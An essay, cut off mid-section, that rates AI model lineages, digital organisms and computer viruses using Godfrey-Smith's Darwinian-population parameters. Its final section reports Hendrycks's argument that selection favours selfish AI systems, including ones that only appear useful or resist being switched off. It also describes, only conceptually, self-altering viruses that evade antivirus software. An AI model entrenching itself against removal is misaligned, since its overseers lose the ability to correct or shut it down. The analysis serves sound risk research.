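# How Darwinian Are AI Populations? Model Lineages, Running Copies and Agent Populations in Godfrey-Smith's Framework

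## From three conditions for natural selection to a graded scale

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population that happens because its members differ, some of those differences affect how much they reproduce, and offspring take after their parents. Charles Darwin developed the idea for plants and animals, but nothing in it is specific to them, and biologists and philosophers have since applied it to viruses, the cells inside a body, words and customs, and computer programs. Populations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are a newer candidate. Companies build new AI models out of earlier ones, outside developers modify published models and publish the results, and one model may run in thousands of copies at once. It is unclear which of these collections can evolve in Darwin's sense, or how well.

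In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population. He treats such populations as more or less Darwinian depending on how they score on several graded properties, so awkward cases don't need a yes-or-no answer. In a set of reviews with the same title (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Kim Sterelny and the evolutionary biologist David Queller challenged the scheme, and Godfrey-Smith replied to each of them.

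### The short formula and its exceptions

Biologists often summarize natural selection as three conditions, usually credited to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes a version from Lewontin's work in 1980. First, members of a species vary in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, the variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Third, different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in later generations. These minimal conditions require some variation, some heredity and some difference in reproductive success, but don't specify how much of each.

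The formula fails as a recipe for change, because a population can have all three ingredients and stay the same. An example that Godfrey-Smith takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon has twelve people who differ in wealth: four own 2 units, four own 1.67 and four own 1.33. Two of the richest have two children each, all with 2 units, and the other two have one child each, with 1.67. Everyone in the middle group has one child; two of these children have 1.67 and two have 1.33. Two of the poorest have one child each, with 1.33, and two have none. So wealth varies, richer people have more children on average, and richer parents tend to have richer children. The heritability, measured as the slope of the line that best predicts a child's wealth from the parent's, is 0.74. Yet the next generation again has four people at each level of wealth, because the tendency of children to be poorer than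 their parents exactly cancels the reproductive advantage of the rich.

The formula can also miss clear cases of selection. Suppose there are two kinds of cell, A and B, and each cell splits into two daughters of its own kind. A cells split every day and B cells every second day. Starting from one of each, there will be 1,024 A cells and 32 B cells after ten days. Yet every cell that split left two offspring, so no cell left more than any other. A cells became more common because they reproduced faster, which a formula based only on the number of offspring per individual leaves out.

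*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* concludes that a short statement cannot both cover every genuine case and predict change reliably. Godfrey-Smith gives up on prediction in his own summary, which describes evolution by natural selection as change due to variation that offspring inherit and that causes different rates of reproduction. This summary allows two things that matter a good deal for AI. First, variation can be directed rather than random, meaning that someone or something produces new variants in the expectation that they will do better, although selection may then explain less of the outcome. Second, selection can be artificial, as when a breeder chooses, because Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance for biology in the line between natural and artificial selection.

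### Five graded parameters

The 2009 book places populations in an imaginary space instead of trying to tighten the formula. Each axis of the space is a property that affects how much selection can achieve, and the book relies mainly on five of them.

Fidelity of heredity, or H, is how closely offspring resemble their parents. It is very high in dividing human cells. From published mutation rates, Godfrey-Smith calculates that one cell division introduces about 1.8 single-letter errors into a genome of some six billion letters, so two cells whose last common ancestor lies 40 divisions back differ at about 144 places. Selection can work with much lower fidelity. Height can evolve even if no two individuals ever have the same height, as long as children are more like their parents than like other people. But if H drops too far, copying mistakes break adaptations down faster than selection builds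 them up. This is usually called error catastrophe, the term Dennett also uses.

A simple calculation shows where "too far" lies. Suppose one type reproduces w times as much as its rivals, and each copy of it is correct with probability q. Suppose also that faulty copies count as rivals and that rivals never mutate back. For every offspring a rival leaves, the favoured type leaves w, of which wq are correct copies. The type persists only if wq exceeds 1, that is, if q exceeds 1/w. A type with a 1.5-fold advantage therefore needs a copying fidelity above about 67%. At 60%, wq is 0.9, and when the type is rare its share of the population falls by roughly a tenth each generation, even though it reproduces more than any of its rivals.

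Above the threshold, fidelity also determines how common the type can become. As the type spreads, it raises the average reproduction of the whole population, and it stops gaining when that average reaches wq, at a share of (wq − 1)/(w − 1). With the same 1.5-fold advantage, the type levels off at 40% of the population if fidelity is 80%, and at 97% if fidelity is 99%. Complex traits are harder to maintain. If the advantage depends on 100 separate parts and each has a 99.9% chance of being copied intact, the whole survives copying about 90% of the time, and selection can keep it. At 99.5% per part, the whole survives only 61% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the trait disappears.

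Perfect copying raises H but supplies no variation. With q at 100%, the favoured type takes over completely, and evolution stops because every member of the population is the same. Copying errors leave the present type with fewer offspring of its own kind, but they are also the only source of a better type unless variation arrives by another route, such as sex or deliberate redesign. Queller notes that Godfrey-Smith himself accepts that fidelity can be too high.

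V, the abundance of variation, covers both how much the members of a population differ now and how steadily new differences arise. Godfrey-Smith mentions that every Red Delicious apple tree descends by cuttings from a single tree in Iowa, so growers have very little variation to select from. When V is low, even strict selection can change the population very little. V can rise again without deliberate intervention, through new mutations. Pinot meunier, one of the champagne grapes, is a clonally propagated vine much like Pinot noir, but a mutation in one of its cell layers makes the plants smaller and the fruit earlier. Growers have preserved that mutation through cuttings for hundreds of years.

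C stands for the continuity of the fitness landscape, a map on which similar designs lie close together and height represents reproductive success. Where C is high, the slopes are gentle, so a small change in a trait brings a small change in fitness. Sterelny gives the eye as an example. In a well-known model of its evolution, each small gain in visual resolution brings a small gain in fitness, so a patch of light-sensitive cells can evolve into an eye with a lens without fitness ever falling. On a rugged landscape, where C is low, a population gets stuck on a local peak even if a much higher one exists. Every small step away from the local peak lowers fitness, and steps large enough to cross the gap nearly always lead to designs with low fitness.

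S is the dependence of reproductive differences on intrinsic character. A feature is intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of what else exists, as with limb length but not standing under the tree that lightning hits. Where S is low, individuals succeed for reasons that have little to do with what they are like, and the population drifts. Low S can go together with inheritance, as it does with location. Possums tend to live near where they were born, so a possum in a lucky spot leaves offspring in the same spot. But as Sterelny reports Godfrey-Smith's argument, this can only make the population denser in good areas and sparser in bad ones, without improving the possums themselves. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* had already made the point behind S with the example of height. If tall individuals have more offspring purely by accident, average height goes up and Lewontin's three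 conditions hold, but natural selection on height has not occurred, because height did not cause the difference in reproduction.

The remaining parameter, α, measures reproductive competition, or how much one individual's extra offspring reduce the number that others can have. It also helps determine where one population ends and another begins. Sterelny mentions possums that live on two Canberra hills separated by a stretch of city and meet only occasionally. There is no sharp line between their being one population and two, but the less a possum's reproductive success on one hill reduces that of possums on the other, the more they look like two.

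To see what α does, suppose a population starts with five individuals of type A, which leave three offspring each and die, and five of type B, which leave two. With unlimited space, ten generations produce 295,245 A's and 5,120 B's. Type A then makes up about 98% of the population, but there are also about a thousand times as many B's as at the start. Now suppose there are only ten slots, filled at random from each generation's offspring. If each generation matches the average outcome, B has about one slot left after five generations and less than a fifth of a slot after ten, so in practice it has usually gone. The shares are the same in both cases, but α changes whether the better reproducer pushes the other out. Where α is low, a population can grow without displacement, and poor variants last as long as there is room for them.

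### Paradigm, minimal and marginal

A paradigm case is a population, such as HIV, that scores well on these parameters and can therefore build complex adaptations step by step. Many populations meet the minimal conditions but fall far short of this. The cells of a worker ant are clearly a Darwinian population, because they interact, reproduce, vary through mutation and pass their mutations on, and some of the mutations affect how fast they divide. But Sterelny says their potential for change is very limited. A marginal case only approximates the minimal conditions, perhaps because it is doubtful whether its members reproduce at all. A buffalo herd that grows and then splits in two might be one. Populations can move between these categories over time, and Sterelny suggests that wolf packs could in principle pass through all three.

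Later authors have used "marginal" more loosely. Queller applies it to anything that has only some of the desired characteristics or has them to an intermediate degree, which would include the ant's cells. The narrow sense is worth keeping because it distinguishes a population that hardly evolves from one that certainly evolves but never gets far.

### Bodies, cells and borrowed machinery

Some individuals are made of smaller things that themselves reproduce, as a body is made of cells. Godfrey-Smith has three further measures for these collectives, which O'Connor (2012) sets out alongside the first five in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. B is the bottleneck, the degree to which the life cycle narrows to a small beginning such as a single fertilised egg. G is the specialisation of reproductive parts, as when only certain cells can give rise to eggs or sperm.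 I is the integration of the whole. A human being is high on all three, while the buffalo herd is low on them because many animals together found the new herd, no special caste does the breeding, and the herd is little more than the buffalo in it.

These measures matter for an organism's parts as well as for the whole organism. The single-celled ancestors of animals competed with each other freely. Cells in a body still divide and mutate, but Dennett points to two parameters that have fallen. α is lower because the cells no longer compete as their ancestors did. S is lower because a cell's chance of contributing to the next generation depends on whether it ended up in the germ line, which depends on its position in the early embryo. A liver cell that divides faster than its neighbours still leaves no descendants in the next generation of animals. Godfrey-Smith calls this movement away from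 the paradigm de-Darwinization. On his account, the process has no purpose and can reverse, as it does in cancer, when body cells start to compete again.

Reproduction comes in several kinds. A bacterium splits using its own machinery, and an animal reproduces through the joint activity of its cells. Genes, chromosomes and viruses depend on machinery outside themselves, which Godfrey-Smith calls scaffolded reproduction. Queller objected to the label because he took it to mean that scaffolded reproducers are less Darwinian. He argued that cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and have them raise their young, yet nobody thinks cowbirds less Darwinian for that. Godfrey-Smith replied that he had never held that view. HIV cannot reproduce without a host cell, and it is still a paradigm case of evolution. Scaffolded reproducers are fragile, because they stop reproducing when the scaffolding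 goes, but while it is in place they can evolve as effectively as anything else. AI models are also scaffolded, since none can copy itself without computers that someone else built and powers, but that alone is no reason to rate them as less Darwinian.

### Disputes about the framework

Dennett admired Godfrey-Smith's space but wanted to add two gradients to it, one of which runs from material to formal copying. When a bacterium divides, each daughter takes over part of the parent's substance. A retrovirus such as HIV passes on only its structure: the infected cell copies the viral sequence into its own DNA and later makes new virus particles, which contain no matter from the old one except by accident. Dennett imagined a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced, let a computer shuffle the two sequences as sex would, and have a laboratory build the resulting DNA and place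 it in a human egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the child, Hal, is their offspring, but denied that this makes inheritance in general a matter of transmitting information. For him, what matters is that a structure in the parents reappears in a new generation, by whatever route. The disagreement hardly affects how populations are rated, since Godfrey-Smith had already written that nothing in the logic of Darwinism requires parents to contribute material. Copying a computer file is formal reproduction, and a population should not be rated lower for reproducing this way.

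Dennett's other gradient, between replication and persistence, causes more trouble. Before anything could replicate, he argues, chemical networks and membranes must have differed in how long they lasted and how much they grew, and this may have been enough to preserve some novelties and prepare the way for replicators. His comparison is with a university's student body, which keeps some characteristics and changes others as people come and go, without ever having offspring. Godfrey-Smith accepts that persistence can stand in for reproduction but calls it a weaker link, and Dennett complains that he gives no grounds for saying so. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* contains the materials for an answer. In one of its cases disease kills more B's than A's and nobody reproduces. The mix changes, but Godfrey-Smith is unwilling to call culling by itself natural selection, although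 he thinks it pointless to draw the border sharply. Culling can only thin out variants that already exist. Reproduction multiplies a good variant, and every additional copy is another chance for something better to turn up. A thing that changes while it persists partly escapes this limit, so Dennett has a point about student bodies, and he would have one about any AI system that people keep updating in place. Godfrey-Smith's reply in the symposium does not take up either gradient by name. (Dennett later proposed other axes, among them comprehension and directed search.)

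Godfrey-Smith and Dennett also argued over whether to describe evolution as a contest between agents with goals, as Richard Dawkins does with selfish genes. Godfrey-Smith thinks this habit encourages "Darwinian paranoia", a phrase he borrows for the readiness to see plots and strategies behind every outcome. Dennett replied that asking who benefits is central to evolutionary thinking, and that biologists do it everywhere from origin-of-life research to cell biology. He also said that Godfrey-Smith does it himself when he explains his best ideas, and that his book has no example of a researcher whom the habit led astray. Queller added that reasoning this way is quicker than building a population-genetic model.

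In his response, Godfrey-Smith narrowed his objection to the idea that some underlying agent must be collecting the benefits; he accepts talk of adaptation and optimal design. In his example of how this idea can mislead, organisms may carry gene A or gene B, each of which lowers its carrier's fitness by making it release a chemical that helps its neighbours. Carrying both genes is lethal. If A-carriers live among B-carriers, and free-riders live among free-riders, both helpful genes spread, although the help from an A never reaches another A and the help from a B never reaches another B. Someone looking for the selfish beneficiary would find none and would wrongly predict that the helping should die out. One can always call both A and B beneficiaries, but that only repeats that both do well. The example shows that asking "who benefits?" can mislead, but not that it often does, and Godfrey-Smith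 concedes that his book keeps no tally of good and bad results. Some AI systems pursue goals in a fairly literal sense, which is a further reason for care, since a population of goal-seekers may or may not be evolving.

Sterelny had doubts about S. A deep pond behind a sound dam is not an intrinsic feature of a beaver, yet beavers with better dams must have left more young, or dam-building would never have evolved. He distinguishes surroundings that an animal happens to have from those it makes and maintains, and thinks only differences in the first kind fail to drive evolution. This seems right, and it suggests that an advantage should count towards S if a member brings it about through its own heritable behaviour, but not if others provide it. Sterelny also brought up ants that live in acacia trees and defend them. This arrangement is complex and well adapted, but the ants and tree never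 reproduce as a unit. Godfrey-Smith replied that ants and acacias are two Darwinian populations, each part of the other's environment, and that the pair is not an evolving individual. A model and the software around it can raise the same question of whether the combination counts as an evolving individual.

The most open-ended of the five parameters is probably α. Sterelny regards it as a placeholder, because each tree in a large forest competes with its neighbours but has practically no effect on trees a kilometre away, and a single number cannot express that. Matthewson (2015), in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that competition is at the core of what makes a population, but argues that it has to be combined with what the biologist Alan Templeton calls exchangeability, roughly the idea that members could take one another's places. Competition alone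 might not be enough because different species can compete too. Barnacles and mussels compete for space on the same rock, and a mussel can take a barnacle's spot, but nobody would put the two species into one population and ask how it evolves. Queller's definition of α already includes exchangeability. Whether exchangeability is part of α or a separate condition makes little difference, provided that one checks whether the competitors are the same sort of thing.

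O'Connor objects more generally that single axes are too rough. A fitness landscape that is moderately smooth all over might average to the same C as one that is half flat and half jagged, though the two would behave quite differently. Fidelity has the same problem, since an organism may pass on some traits faithfully and others hardly at all. Splitting each axis into several would help, but the space would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. Godfrey-Smith anticipated some of this. He calls his list of parameters "obviously incomplete", describes the space as a heuristic, and says that if pressed he would retreat to scoring populations as high, intermediate or low, or perhaps just high or low. O'Connor is not fully satisfied, because a coarse score can hide a relevant difference as easily as a precise one. She advises keeping in mind what the tool is for. It helps in comparing populations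 and in finding out what holds one back, and a rating that combines unlike things should be accompanied by a statement that it does.

### Rating a population of AI systems

Current AI models are large neural networks. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what output it gives for a particular input. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs come closer to what the developers want. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that starts from weights someone has already trained. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text it is working on) and possibly its own memory. An agent, in the AI sense, is a model inside a program that lets it carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code.

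The members of an AI population could be weights files, instances or agents with stores of notes, and the choice can decide how Darwinian the population appears. A similar problem arises with genes, which Godfrey-Smith doubted were good Darwinian individuals, partly because there are too many ways to count them. Queller proposed counting each variable position in the DNA as a separate population whose members are single letters. This solved the counting problem but created others, as Godfrey-Smith showed in his reply. A population of single letters has only four possible kinds of member, so it is hard even to ask about gradual change, and S falls because a letter's fate depends so much on the letters around it. Treating individual weights as the members of an AI population would create much the same problems.

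Each case therefore calls for the same steps, in the same order:

1. Name the members. Exact duplicates count separately: for Godfrey-Smith a bacterium and its identical daughter are two individuals, because what matters is how many things there are and not how many types.
2. State the parent-offspring relation, meaning which earlier member or members are responsible for a new one, and for which of its features.
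3. Decide what counts as reproduction, as opposed to growth or persistence. Strawberry plants send out runners that root and become new plants, and botanists disagree about whether this is reproduction. Godfrey-Smith's test is permissive. If the new plants vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass their quirks on, that is enough for Darwinian change.
4. Rate H, V, C, S and α as low, medium or high, with reasons.

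| Parameter | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H | Offspring are hardly more like their parents than like anyone else | Small differences last through many rounds of copying |
| V | Members are nearly identical and new differences are rare | Members differ, and new differences keep arriving |
| C | Small changes often ruin or transform a member's prospects | Small changes bring small gains or losses |
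| S | Luck, location or outside support decides who reproduces | Members' own features decide |
| α | There is room for everyone's offspring | Each extra offspring takes a place from another member |

Medium covers the cases in between, including those where different traits would get different ratings. A population's placement consists of its five ratings. Each rating taken from a published source appears with the source's name. The others are judgements based on the evidence given with them, and a reader who weighs that evidence differently may reasonably move a population up or down.

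## Digital organisms and computer viruses

Digital organisms are small programs that researchers keep in a simulated computer, where they copy themselves imperfectly and compete for room. Computer viruses also copy themselves, and they spread across real machines, but they hardly evolve without a programmer's help. Both are sequences of machine instructions, so their different places in Godfrey-Smith's framework must be due to something other than the digital medium.

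### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) introduced Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs share a memory that Ray calls the soup. Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that long and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program. The members of this population are the individual running programs, and the parent of each is the program whose instructions it received.

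The soup holds about 60,000 instructions, and each program gets a short slice of processor time in turn. Once the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs enter at the bottom, and execution errors move a program up, so badly flawed programs die early and the risk of death generally rises with age. The simulator also flips bits at random, usually about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring start with a copying error. At a slower background rate, it flips bits in programs already in the soup.

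*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Ray) describes how a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the pattern 1100, and the program ends with 1110. If an error turns the first pattern into the second, the program treats the start of its copying routine as its own end. It then measures its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring of that length, which lack the routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra only stops programs from overwriting each other, not from running each other's code, so they use a neighbour's copying routine. When selection favours small size, these parasites have an advantage over their hosts. When hosts become scarce, most parasites can no longer find a copying routine within reach, their errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover.

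A long arms race followed. Programs of 79 instructions appeared that resisted the parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could overcome this resistance. Hyper-parasites appeared next and drove the parasites extinct by taking over their processors and making them copy the hyper-parasites' code. The hyper-parasites' descendants included programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours and, eventually, 27-instruction cheaters that sat between these neighbours and intercepted control as it passed from one to another. Ray had designed none of this into the ancestor. The parasites are scaffolded reproducers, like HIV, and they evolved despite depending on hosts.

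Tierra's programs also became more efficient. Under selection for small size, the shortest program shrank to 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to reproduce, compared with the ancestor's 839. At the end of another run, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. This saves time on checking whether the copying is finished and jumping back to the start. Ray wondered how random bit flips could have produced the technique, since it works only when every component is in place, but he had not examined that run in detail and could not trace the steps.

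### The Avida experiment

Avida, a later platform for digital organisms, lets researchers trace such steps exactly. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how a difficult function evolves. Each population lived on a grid of 3,600 cells and started from identical copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself. Each new organism went at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, killing any organism already there. The organisms needed energy to run their instructions and could get more by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings.

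Harder functions brought larger rewards. NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, is the only one of Avida's 26 instructions that performs logic by itself. Organisms had to combine NANDs to perform any other function, and the reward doubled with each NAND the function requires. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, outputs 1 wherever two strings match and 0 wherever they differ. It requires at least five NANDs, and performing it multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32. Organisms received no reward for an output with even one wrong bit.

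The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

This is a direct test of C, because the rules for copying, mutation, space and death were the same throughout, and only the relation between what an organism could do and how fast it reproduced had changed. The EQU-only populations failed even though they tried more genotypes, about 21.5 million each on average, against 12.2 million where all nine functions were rewarded. They also had smaller genomes and faster generations. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not favor keeping the pieces from which EQU could be built.

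The middle row of the table shows that no single simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two simpler functions, and the drop from 46% to 34% was not statistically significant. Its evolution depended on having enough useful intermediate stages, in whatever order.

The result also supports O'Connor's worry about expressing C as one number. When only EQU is rewarded, the landscape for logical ability is flat nearly everywhere rather than jagged, with one very high peak, and most small changes in that ability have no effect on energy. Even the landscape on which EQU evolved was more like a staircase than a gentle slope, since every new function at least doubled the energy supply. The experiment therefore tests the effect of having a series of rewarded steps, which is the part of C that matters most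 for complex adaptations.

Sometimes a harmful mutation was necessary for EQU to evolve. In the lineage that the researchers studied most closely, EQU first appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of these destroyed the ability to perform NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the mutation was necessary for EQU in that program. Something similar happened in two other populations.

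Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had unfairly favoured the evolution of EQU by rewarding simpler functions it could build on. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. The reply is fair as a defence of Darwin, but it limits what we can conclude from the experiment about other software. People chose to reward the intermediate steps, and a population without such rewards, natural or artificial, may not evolve complex functions however well it copies itself.

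### How close are digital organisms to the paradigm?

Digital organisms score high on H, although their copying is far less exact than a computer's normally is. At Avida's error rates, about 80% of the ancestor's offspring have no mutations. The first program to perform EQU in the closely studied population depended on 35 of its 60 instructions, and about 92% of copies would have no substitutions in those 35. Even if every insertion or deletion destroyed the function, about 83% of copies would keep it. A copy that loses only EQU gets one thirty-second of the energy, so by the earlier threshold calculation a fidelity of just over 3% would be enough to maintain EQU. In Tierra, H varies during a run. Parasites sometimes scramble code as they copy, and Ray observed chaotic periods in which no program produced offspring that were even its own size.

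V is high because new mutations arise constantly. Over several days, Tierra accumulated more than 29,000 different self-copying programs. Ray's tests of mutation rates show the tension between V and H. When every program or every second program mutated in each generation, the genomes broke down and the population often died out. Mutating one program in four gave the fastest improvement without that danger, and improvement slowed as the rate fell further.

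C is medium. Improvements can accumulate, but Tierra's shrinking programs got stuck at different lengths in different runs, some at 22 instructions and others at 27 or 30. In Avida, C falls to low when only EQU is rewarded. S is high in Avida, where an organism's own code largely determines how fast it reproduces, although a newborn kills a random neighbour. S is closer to medium in Tierra, because a parasite's success also depends on which programs are nearby. α is high in both systems, since new programs have room only if others die. As in Sterelny's forest, though, competition is partly local, because a birth in Avida directly threatens only the adjacent cells.

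These ratings put digital organisms near the paradigm cases, and nobody chooses which individual reproduces. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the surroundings. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they count Tierra as an ecosystem. Avida falls in between, since researchers fix what earns energy but let the organisms reproduce by themselves, unlike evolutionary search that picks parents by benchmark score.

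Tierra and Avida are paradigm cases in the sense that selection builds complex adaptations in them step by step, but neither has shown anything like the range of what evolution has produced in living things. Ray described Tierra as capable of open-ended evolution but placed it "far short of the Cambrian explosion", the burst of diversification in which dozens of major animal groups appeared. He planned to build in organised sex and multicellularity, which had not evolved on their own. The programs that reproduced only in groups had no specialised reproducers and formed no new individual with offspring of its own. The experimenters chose the EQU function in advance, and a person can write it in 19 instructions.

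### Why ordinary viruses hardly evolve

A computer virus is a program that copies itself onto other machines, usually by attaching itself to files or other programs. A worm does the same without a host file. If each installed copy counts as a member of the population, its parent is the copy that produced it, so reproduction is easy to recognise. Copies also differ greatly in how many further copies they produce. But in *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases because they have no mutation or recombination to produce variation. Lenski and colleagues make a similar point, noting that viruses mutate only through direct intervention, whereas Avida's organisms mutate spontaneously.

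A virus whose copies are all identical is "marginal" in the narrow sense. It reproduces with near-perfect heredity, but its copies don't vary, so it meets the minimal conditions only in part. A population that includes different versions written by programmers does meet them, because the versions pass on their differences and some spread further than others. Selection can then make the better version more common. But this does little to produce a still better one, because a million copies are no more likely than one to yield an improvement unless their success encourages a programmer to write a new version.

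Real computers occasionally make copying errors, and Boudry and Friederich mention faulty equipment and cosmic rays among the causes. Such errors would seldom help a virus, because ordinary machine code is brittle. Ray held that virtually none of the possible programs work, so a random change almost certainly breaks a program. This was one reason he built a simulated computer. He also worried that programs evolving on real machines might become viruses that are hard to eradicate, though he recognised that brittleness might make that fear unnecessary. He gave Tierra only 32 instructions, with no numbers inside them, and let programs find each other's code by matching patterns instead of by exact addresses. Both features make a mutated program more likely to still run.

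Brittleness is less of an obstacle when a large language model, an AI model trained on text and code, proposes the changes than when they are random. Ray cited the programs of Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a shared memory, as another example of software that copies itself without evolving. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* uses large language models to evolve programs for the same game. Software with low C under random mutation may therefore not have low C under directed variation.

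S depends on the population. Among identical copies, all differences in spread must come from external circumstances, such as whether a copy lands on a well-connected machine or one with up-to-date protection. Among different versions, the ability to break in or hide also matters. α is low while vulnerable machines are plentiful, because an infection in one office does not make it harder for a copy in another to spread. It would rise if few vulnerable machines remained and infection by one version kept others out.

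| Parameter | Tierra and Avida | Ordinary computer viruses |
|---|---|---|
| H | High, except in Tierra's chaotic periods | High |
| V | High | Low |
| C | Medium; low in Avida if only EQU pays | Low under random change |
| S | High in Avida, medium in Tierra | Low among identical copies, medium among versions |
| α | High | Low while vulnerable machines are plentiful |

### Viruses that alter themselves

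Some viruses do produce variation without further help from a programmer. Boudry mentions viruses built to mutate their own code to evade antivirus software. Suppose such a virus rearranges its instructions whenever it copies itself, without ever changing its behaviour. Its copies may all have different code. Whether this variation counts as useful V depends on what antivirus software detects and on whether offspring inherit their parent's arrangement of instructions.

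If antivirus software recognises viruses by their code, a change in a virus's code can affect its survival without changing what it does. But a disguise that changes at every copying cannot spread, however good it is, because no offspring inherits it. If nine copies in ten keep the disguise and it gives a 1.5-fold advantage, the product wq from the earlier calculation is 1.35 and the disguise can become more common. Selection would then adapt the virus to the software, at least in appearance. A virus that reshuffles its code at every copying is also harder to recognise, but that benefit comes from a mechanism that its programmer supplied and every copy shares.

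Changes that don't affect function can also make new functions possible later. Nearly half the steps leading to EQU in the closely studied Avida lineage had no effect on fitness, and a later mutation could turn the accumulated code to a new use. A virus that only rewrites itself into equivalent code never puts that code to a new use. Self-alteration therefore raises V to medium at most, and only for disguise. Boudry calls viruses the closest analogue to AI systems that escape human control and copy themselves, and points out that malware and its defenders have been in an arms race for decades. But much of the novelty on the attackers' side has come from people writing new viruses, so the length of the arms race is weak evidence about how software would evolve if it could generate useful variation itself.

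## Successive models from one laboratory

Unlike Tierra's programs and computer viruses, large language models such as GPT-5 and Claude do not copy themselves. Their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, decide when to build the next model and what to change. Whether GPT-5 descends from GPT-4 depends on what passed from the older model to the newer one, not on their version numbers, which the company can choose freely.

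### What a new model gets from an old one

This population consists of the separately trained models of competing laboratories, and each laboratory's series of models is a possible lineage within it. One series would hardly make a population by itself, because a laboratory usually offers only a few models at a time. Laboratories run many copies of each model, but engineers don't build the next model from one server's copy rather than another's, so extra copies count here as growth, not reproduction. A model reproduces, if at all, when it contributes to a new one.

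Laboratories reuse computer code from one model to the next, including the architecture, which is the arrangement of a network's parts. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had almost the same architecture as GPT-2. Laboratories also reuse much of their training data and the recipe, meaning the order of the training stages, the settings and the tests. They do not always reuse the weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights, and engineers could not simply have copied GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights into GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Sometimes engineers continue training from existing weights, so the new model starts out identical to the old one. An older model's outputs can also become training data. Anthropic has described a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the rewritten answers help to train a new version.

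To tell which of these make the old model a parent, we can ask whether the new model would be different if the old one had turned out differently. If GPT-4's final weights had been different but the engineers had still used the same code, data and recipe, a successor trained from scratch would be the same. The two models resemble each other as two cars from one factory do, and neither model is the other's parent. Reused weights and outputs pass the test, since any quirk in them can reappear in the new model. Engineers' decisions are harder to classify. If engineers notice that the old model invents references and change the recipe to stop it, the old model has influenced the new one, but the new one has not inherited the fault.

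The engineer Eric Drexler has pointed out that selection in AI development acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures. This suggests that the reproducing members of the population could be recipes, with trained models as their products, somewhat as a body is the product of its genes. Parenthood is then much clearer, because engineers copy a recipe, edit it and keep the version that produces the better model. Training is selection only in a loose sense, though, because it adjusts all the weights of one network little by little, without comparing the offspring of rival networks. Researchers who try several architectures or training procedures and keep the best come much closer to what a breeder does.

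### Hendrycks's case for natural selection

Hendrycks (2023) makes the best-known argument that AI development is already Darwinian. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that competing AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions and that selection will therefore tend to make them selfish. This argument does not depend on a strict notion of parenthood. He calls behavior selfish if it spreads one's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not one intends it to. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

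He expects variation because companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, and because groups of varied systems often make better decisions than a single one. For heredity he uses the broader term retention, which requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones. This can happen when developers modify an existing system, or when an AI imitates another or helps to design it. He argues that retention occurs even when developers train from scratch, because they reuse effective architectures, datasets and training environments, which shape the new system "in the same way that humans are shaped by their environment". This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because biologists who estimate heritability try to separate what children inherit from their parents from the effects of a shared environment, which can make relatives alike without any inheritance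 between them.

Differences in fitness come from adoption. People will copy and build on systems that are accurate and efficient, but also on systems that only appear useful or are hard to switch off. Suppose a company has one system that is easy to remove and another that is embedded in its daily work. When the company next cuts costs, the embedded one is more likely to survive, although nobody chose it for that reason. Hendrycks adds that competition has already pushed developers from programs with rules people could inspect, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, towards neural networks that even their makers do not fully understand.

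An appendix to the paper restates the conditions more exactly and credits them to Godfrey-Smith's 2007 article. A trait will evolve by natural selection in a population with discrete generations if

1. individuals vary in the trait,
2. the trait varies together with how much information individuals leave, partly because the trait causes the difference, and
3. the variation can be retained, without developmental bias.

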